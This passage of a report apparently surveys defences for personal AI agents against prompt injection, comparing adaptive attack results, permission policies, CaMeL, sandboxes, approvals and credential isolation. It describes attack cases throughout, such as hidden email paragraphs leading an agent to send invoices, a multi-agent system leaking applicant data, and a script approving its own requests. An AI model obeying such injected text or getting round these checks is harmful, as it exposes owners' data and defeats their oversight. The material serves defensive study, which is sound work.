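Agents' posts could also influence later models if developers collect them as training data. Brach and colleagues tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on their Moltbook collection. After the strongest training, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the decline seems to come from training on forum posts in general rather than on agents' posts in particular.

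## Tests of sandboxes, permission models and other defences

Owners can't keep hostile text away from an agent that reads their email, so their safety depends on what happens after the agent reads it. Some defences make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, while others limit what the agent can do if it follows them. Both kinds can also block legitimate tasks, since a rule that stops a theft may also stop a reply the owner asked for.

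### Training and detection

Developers train a model against injection by collecting successful attacks and teaching the model to finish the user's task without obeying them. Detection adds a second model that screens incoming text for attacks. A third method takes fewer resources because it changes only the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In the researchers' automated search, a language model proposed variations on an attack, a program scored the results, and the best variations became the starting point for the next round. The table shows results for some of the defences against injection.

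| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Puts special markers around untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to put the user's request first | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
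| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. In a contest with more than 500 participants, the contestants collectively beat the defence in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of them.

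These rates apply to a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. The search against the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing Ruth wouldn't see. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. But the results show that a rate near zero on fixed attacks gives almost no assurance against someone who keeps trying.

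Detectors can also stop an agent from completing a user's task, because discarding a suspicious email removes the information the agent needed from it. In AgentDojo tests reported in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), PromptGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 33.3% to 10.3%, but the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 44.5% to 25.5%.

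### Whether more attacks make better training

In the same paper, agents trained on a larger set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests, Zorz reported in November (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026).

The experiment used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to search for working injections across 560 practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the cases and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and found 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each collection of attacks, then tested these copies against three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 new cases. They did the same with a second model, Llama-8B. The training methods were reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes, and supervised fine-tuning, which has it imitate good examples.

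The table gives the number of cases, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three methods worked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

This is weak evidence that a larger collection does harm. On Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size, 1,783 attacks against 1,671, so those results hardly test the effect of size. On Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's collection was much larger, one result supported the claim and the other went against it. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training made an agent less safe than an untrained one. Zorz adds that the team chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already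 worked on them.

The experiment shows that an attack program's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its attacks are for training. The researchers think that such programs find one trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, and keep rewording it. Their own program, PIPETTE, gets an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and training on it gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. Variety seems to matter more than number, though the three collections differed in other ways too.

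Training can also make an agent less useful. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. PIPETTE's full training method avoided this loss. It teaches the model to check whether the latest text is meant to redirect the task and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases against PIPETTE-trained models. Stronger attackers may succeed more often, because the model that rewrote the injections was small and its instructions didn't mention PIPETTE's defence. In the same tests, attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues achieved 96% against it. The two teams used different test cases, but such a wide gap suggests the strength of the attacker matters a great deal.

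### Permission rules

Rules outside the model can still work when training fails. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a written policy. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. A rule can also specify whether the program responds to a refused call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message.

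Suppose Ruth asks her agent to answer the museum's question about a delivery date. In a simplified version of Progent's notation, her policy might be:

```text
allow   read_message   when sender == "loans@museum.example"

allow   send_message   when to == "loans@museum.example"
                       and attachments.length == 0

forbid  create_forwarding_rule   when true
                       fallback: ask the user
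```

The agent reads the museum's message and calls `send_message` with the museum's address, the delivery date and no attachments. The call meets both conditions of the second rule, so Progent allows it.

Now suppose the museum's message includes a forwarded email from a supplier, with a hidden paragraph asking for last month's invoices. The model obeys and calls `send_message` with the supplier's address and the invoices attached. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it. The error message reminds the agent of Ruth's request, so the agent can still answer the museum.

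Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so it would block forwarding even without the last rule. But that rule also makes Progent prompt Ruth, and it overrides any rule that allows forwarding, because Progent applies "forbid" rules first.

Ruth wouldn't want to write a policy for every request, so a language model writes the first one from her request alone. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

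$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any change that allows a new call needs approval. For example, if the museum asks the agent to send a copy to its registrar, the policy has to allow a second address, and Ruth can decide whether that makes sense.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's ability to complete tasks. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval. However, the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions in that test. The low rate therefore depended on the policy-writing model not proposing dangerous rules, rather than on the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

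*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents the rules from loosening silently, but Ruth could still approve a bad change. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a reply that promises the museum a discount.

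### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed the design after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

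Suppose Ruth asks for a reply to the museum's latest email with the delivery date from her calendar. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model sees Ruth's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds out which job it concerns, looks up that job in the calendar and sends the date to the museum.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model doesn't see the results.
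3. A second model reads the email and extracts the name of the job. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these tags let CaMeL control where data goes as well as which steps the agent takes.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

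A hidden paragraph in the email reaches only the second model. It could make that model return the wrong job, so the museum gets the wrong date, but it can't make the agent forward the invoices because the program has no step that does so.

The tags protect steps that are already in the program. If Ruth asks the agent to send a contract to the address given in an email, an injection could substitute the attacker's address. The program's steps would stay the same, but a policy could block the call because the attacker isn't among the people allowed to read the contract.

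On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 1.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 1.3% on Llama-8B. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 57.7% of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. Llama-8B completed about the same share with and without it.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its tracking, in which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies two gaps. The tracking misses what someone can infer when a conditional step doesn't run, and it doesn't cover the loop that retries a failed program.

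The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent notifications. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

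One proposed defence sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for multiple agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with separate channels. CaMeL rarely failed in that test when each agent used it separately, but an attacker who knows about the failure can aim for it.

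### Tasks whose steps emerge along the way

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that CaMeL's separation of planning from data provides no solution when the untrusted data specifies the necessary steps. If Ruth asks her agent to complete the museum's registration process and the steps are in an email, the planning model can't write the program before the agent reads the email.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require it, involving shopping, GitHub and everyday chores. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds can't finish. For example, a shop might tell the agent to fetch a one-time code from the user's mailbox before it can pay.

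The table shows results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a trained model. DRIFT makes a plan at the start, but a separate check can allow departures from it.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
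| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign (70B) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security has no practical value here because the agent completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues report that Progent had trouble selecting the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful.

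The test's design may explain part of this poor result. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish without asking. This allows automatic scoring but removes the user's chance to approve a sensible change of plan. CaMeL also needs detailed policies for each group of tasks, which is why *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left it out of its own AgentDyn tests. Even with better policies, the planning model couldn't plan in advance for steps that appear only in an email.

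Meta SecAlign seems to offer the best balance in the table, and Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical defence. But AgentDyn used a standard fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues defeated Meta SecAlign 96% of the time.

Newer models without any added defence also resisted most of AgentDyn's attacks. The success rate was at most 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when the researchers tailored the attacks to the tasks. The researchers caution that their attacks are weak against current models, so these rates don't show what a skilled attacker could do or whether strict limits are worth their drawbacks.

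### File and network isolation

AgentDojo and AgentDyn simulate the services that agents use, so they don't test whether a real sandbox works. The best evidence on that comes from penetration tests. But even a sandbox without flaws doesn't prevent every attack.

Suppose Ruth runs her agent in a container with access to one folder, which holds her translation for the museum. The container can connect only to the model's provider, her mail provider and a code host that supplies software. An attacker has taken control of the model through a prompt injection.

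| What the attacker wants | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the passwords saved in Ruth's browser | Fails | The browser's files are outside the container |
| Send the translation to the attacker's website | Fails | The container can't connect to that address |
| Upload the translation to the attacker's account at the code host | Works | The container can connect to the code host |
| Email the translation to the attacker | Works | The container can connect to the mail provider |
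| Delete the translation | Works | The agent can change files in the folder |

A network filter that checks only the destination can't tell Ruth's account at the code host from the attacker's. The filter could limit the agent to downloads, and Ruth could give the agent a copy of the translation to work on. The email is harder to stop because she wants the agent to send mail, so she needs a rule about recipients, like the one in her Progent policy.

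Isolation is still worth having because it protects files unrelated to the task, however cleverly the attacker words the injection. It limits the agent little when the work fits in one folder, but much more when a user wants help with everything on their laptop.

### Approving without reading

When a rule doesn't determine whether to allow an action, the software can ask the owner for approval. Meta's Rule of Two relies on such approval for the riskiest combinations of privileges. No attacks succeeded in Progent's tests with manual review, which shows how well approval can work when the reviewer is careful.

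People in the middle of a task are much less careful. Only 13.6% of the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused a clearly dangerous command. The figure doesn't separate testers who never read the command from those who read it and misjudged it.

Frequent requests probably make the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is hostile. She would see a hostile request about once every 100 days, after approving about 5,000 harmless ones. If software could settle 94% of the requests, she would see only three a day, or about 300 before the hostile one. Progent's automatic handling of safe changes therefore matters for security as well as convenience.

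The request also has to show what the agent will do. The developers of the GitHub assistant that IBM tested treated a tag as consent, though the person who applied it couldn't see the hidden instructions. If Ruth's agent wants to email someone new, the request should show her the address and the attachments. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because an injection can influence it. The request should appear somewhere the agent can't click, because a script approved its own requests in the attack on Claude's Dispatch feature.

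### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent can use a credential without holding it. Suppose a small program outside Ruth's container holds the access token for her mailbox. The agent asks this program to send a message, and the program checks the request, attaches the token and passes the request to the mail provider. The token never enters the model's context or the container's files.

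If a separate program holds the agent's mail token, an injection can't get the agent to reveal it, because the agent doesn't have it. This would also have helped in the meltdown experiment, where an agent printed every secret on its machine while looking for one value. But the program has to be the only route to the token. In the AgentCorruption attack on Amazon's platform, the agent could ask an internal service for credentials.

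Short lifetimes limit the damage if a token leaks. The leaked credentials in *Keys on Doormats* still worked after 12 months on average, but a token that expires after an hour would have been useless for nearly all of that time. The longer-lived refresh token needs the same protection.

The separate program can also request narrower tokens for particular jobs. To summarize Ruth's inbox, the agent needs only a token for reading mail. If an injection then makes the agent try to send an email, the mail provider will reject the request, even if the policy on Ruth's laptop has a mistake.

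Hiding the token doesn't prevent its misuse. If the program sends any message the agent requests, an attacker who controls the agent can still email Ruth's invoices to a stranger. Credential isolation does keep the attacker from using her mailbox without the agent, including after she has shut the agent down.

### What OpenClaw ships by default

OpenClaw's defaults mostly control who may talk to the agent. They keep the gateway local. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message. In group chats, the agent responds only in approved groups, and usually only when someone mentions it.

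There are exceptions to OpenClaw's safer settings. A few workplace chat channels trust every member of the workspace. The ready-made container images expose the gateway to the network by default, so owners need to add authentication. Someone who chooses a container to protect their files could therefore make the gateway easier for strangers to reach. OpenClaw provides a command that checks whether an installation has drifted from the safer settings.

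The defaults do much less to limit an agent that obeys an injection, because command approvals and the sandbox for untrusted code are off. An owner can require approval for commands, but OpenClaw describes these approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent. Each approval is tied to the exact request, which makes it harder to swap in a different command afterwards, but OpenClaw tracks the files a command uses only on a "best-effort" basis.

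Pairing codes stop a stranger from giving Ruth's agent orders over chat, but they don't protect it from orders in a hidden paragraph of an email, because Ruth has asked the agent to read her email.

### The objection that strict limits make agents useless

People use agents because they don't want to spell out every step. If Ruth has to list the permitted recipients, approve each change of plan and keep the agent away from most of her files, she might find it quicker to answer the museum herself. AgentDyn partly supports this objection, since the strictest designs completed few or none of its tasks.

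One answer is to accept a less capable agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs that keep untrusted data from steering an agent. In the simplest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions. Willison (2025), in a post of the same name, quotes the researchers as saying that they deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" and consider this a worthwhile trade-off. The simplest design would suit the museum's website agent, which could choose among prepared answers about tickets and opening hours, but not an assistant that Ruth uses for whatever comes up.

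Other designers expect the loss in completed tasks to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their separate channels reduced the number of completed tasks less when the underlying model was more capable, and only modestly for the strongest models. Better planning can help an agent prepare for more of the things an unread email might say, though it can't reveal what the email does say.

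Designers can also combine looser rules with a model trained to resist attacks, which leaves fewer attacks for the rules to block. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of 6.8% without an added defence. Progent reduced it to 0.5% with little or no loss of completed tasks. These tests again used fixed attacks and fairly predictable tasks.

Some of the useful instructions that defences block are also hard to tell apart from attacks. One of AgentDyn's helpful instructions is an email from a friend who asks the user to buy a light bulb and gives the login details for the friend's own shopping account. In the benchmark, the agent is supposed to follow such instructions, though a scammer with stolen login details could send an identical email. A defence that stops the agent here prevents it from completing the task, but many owners would probably want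 the agent to ask first.
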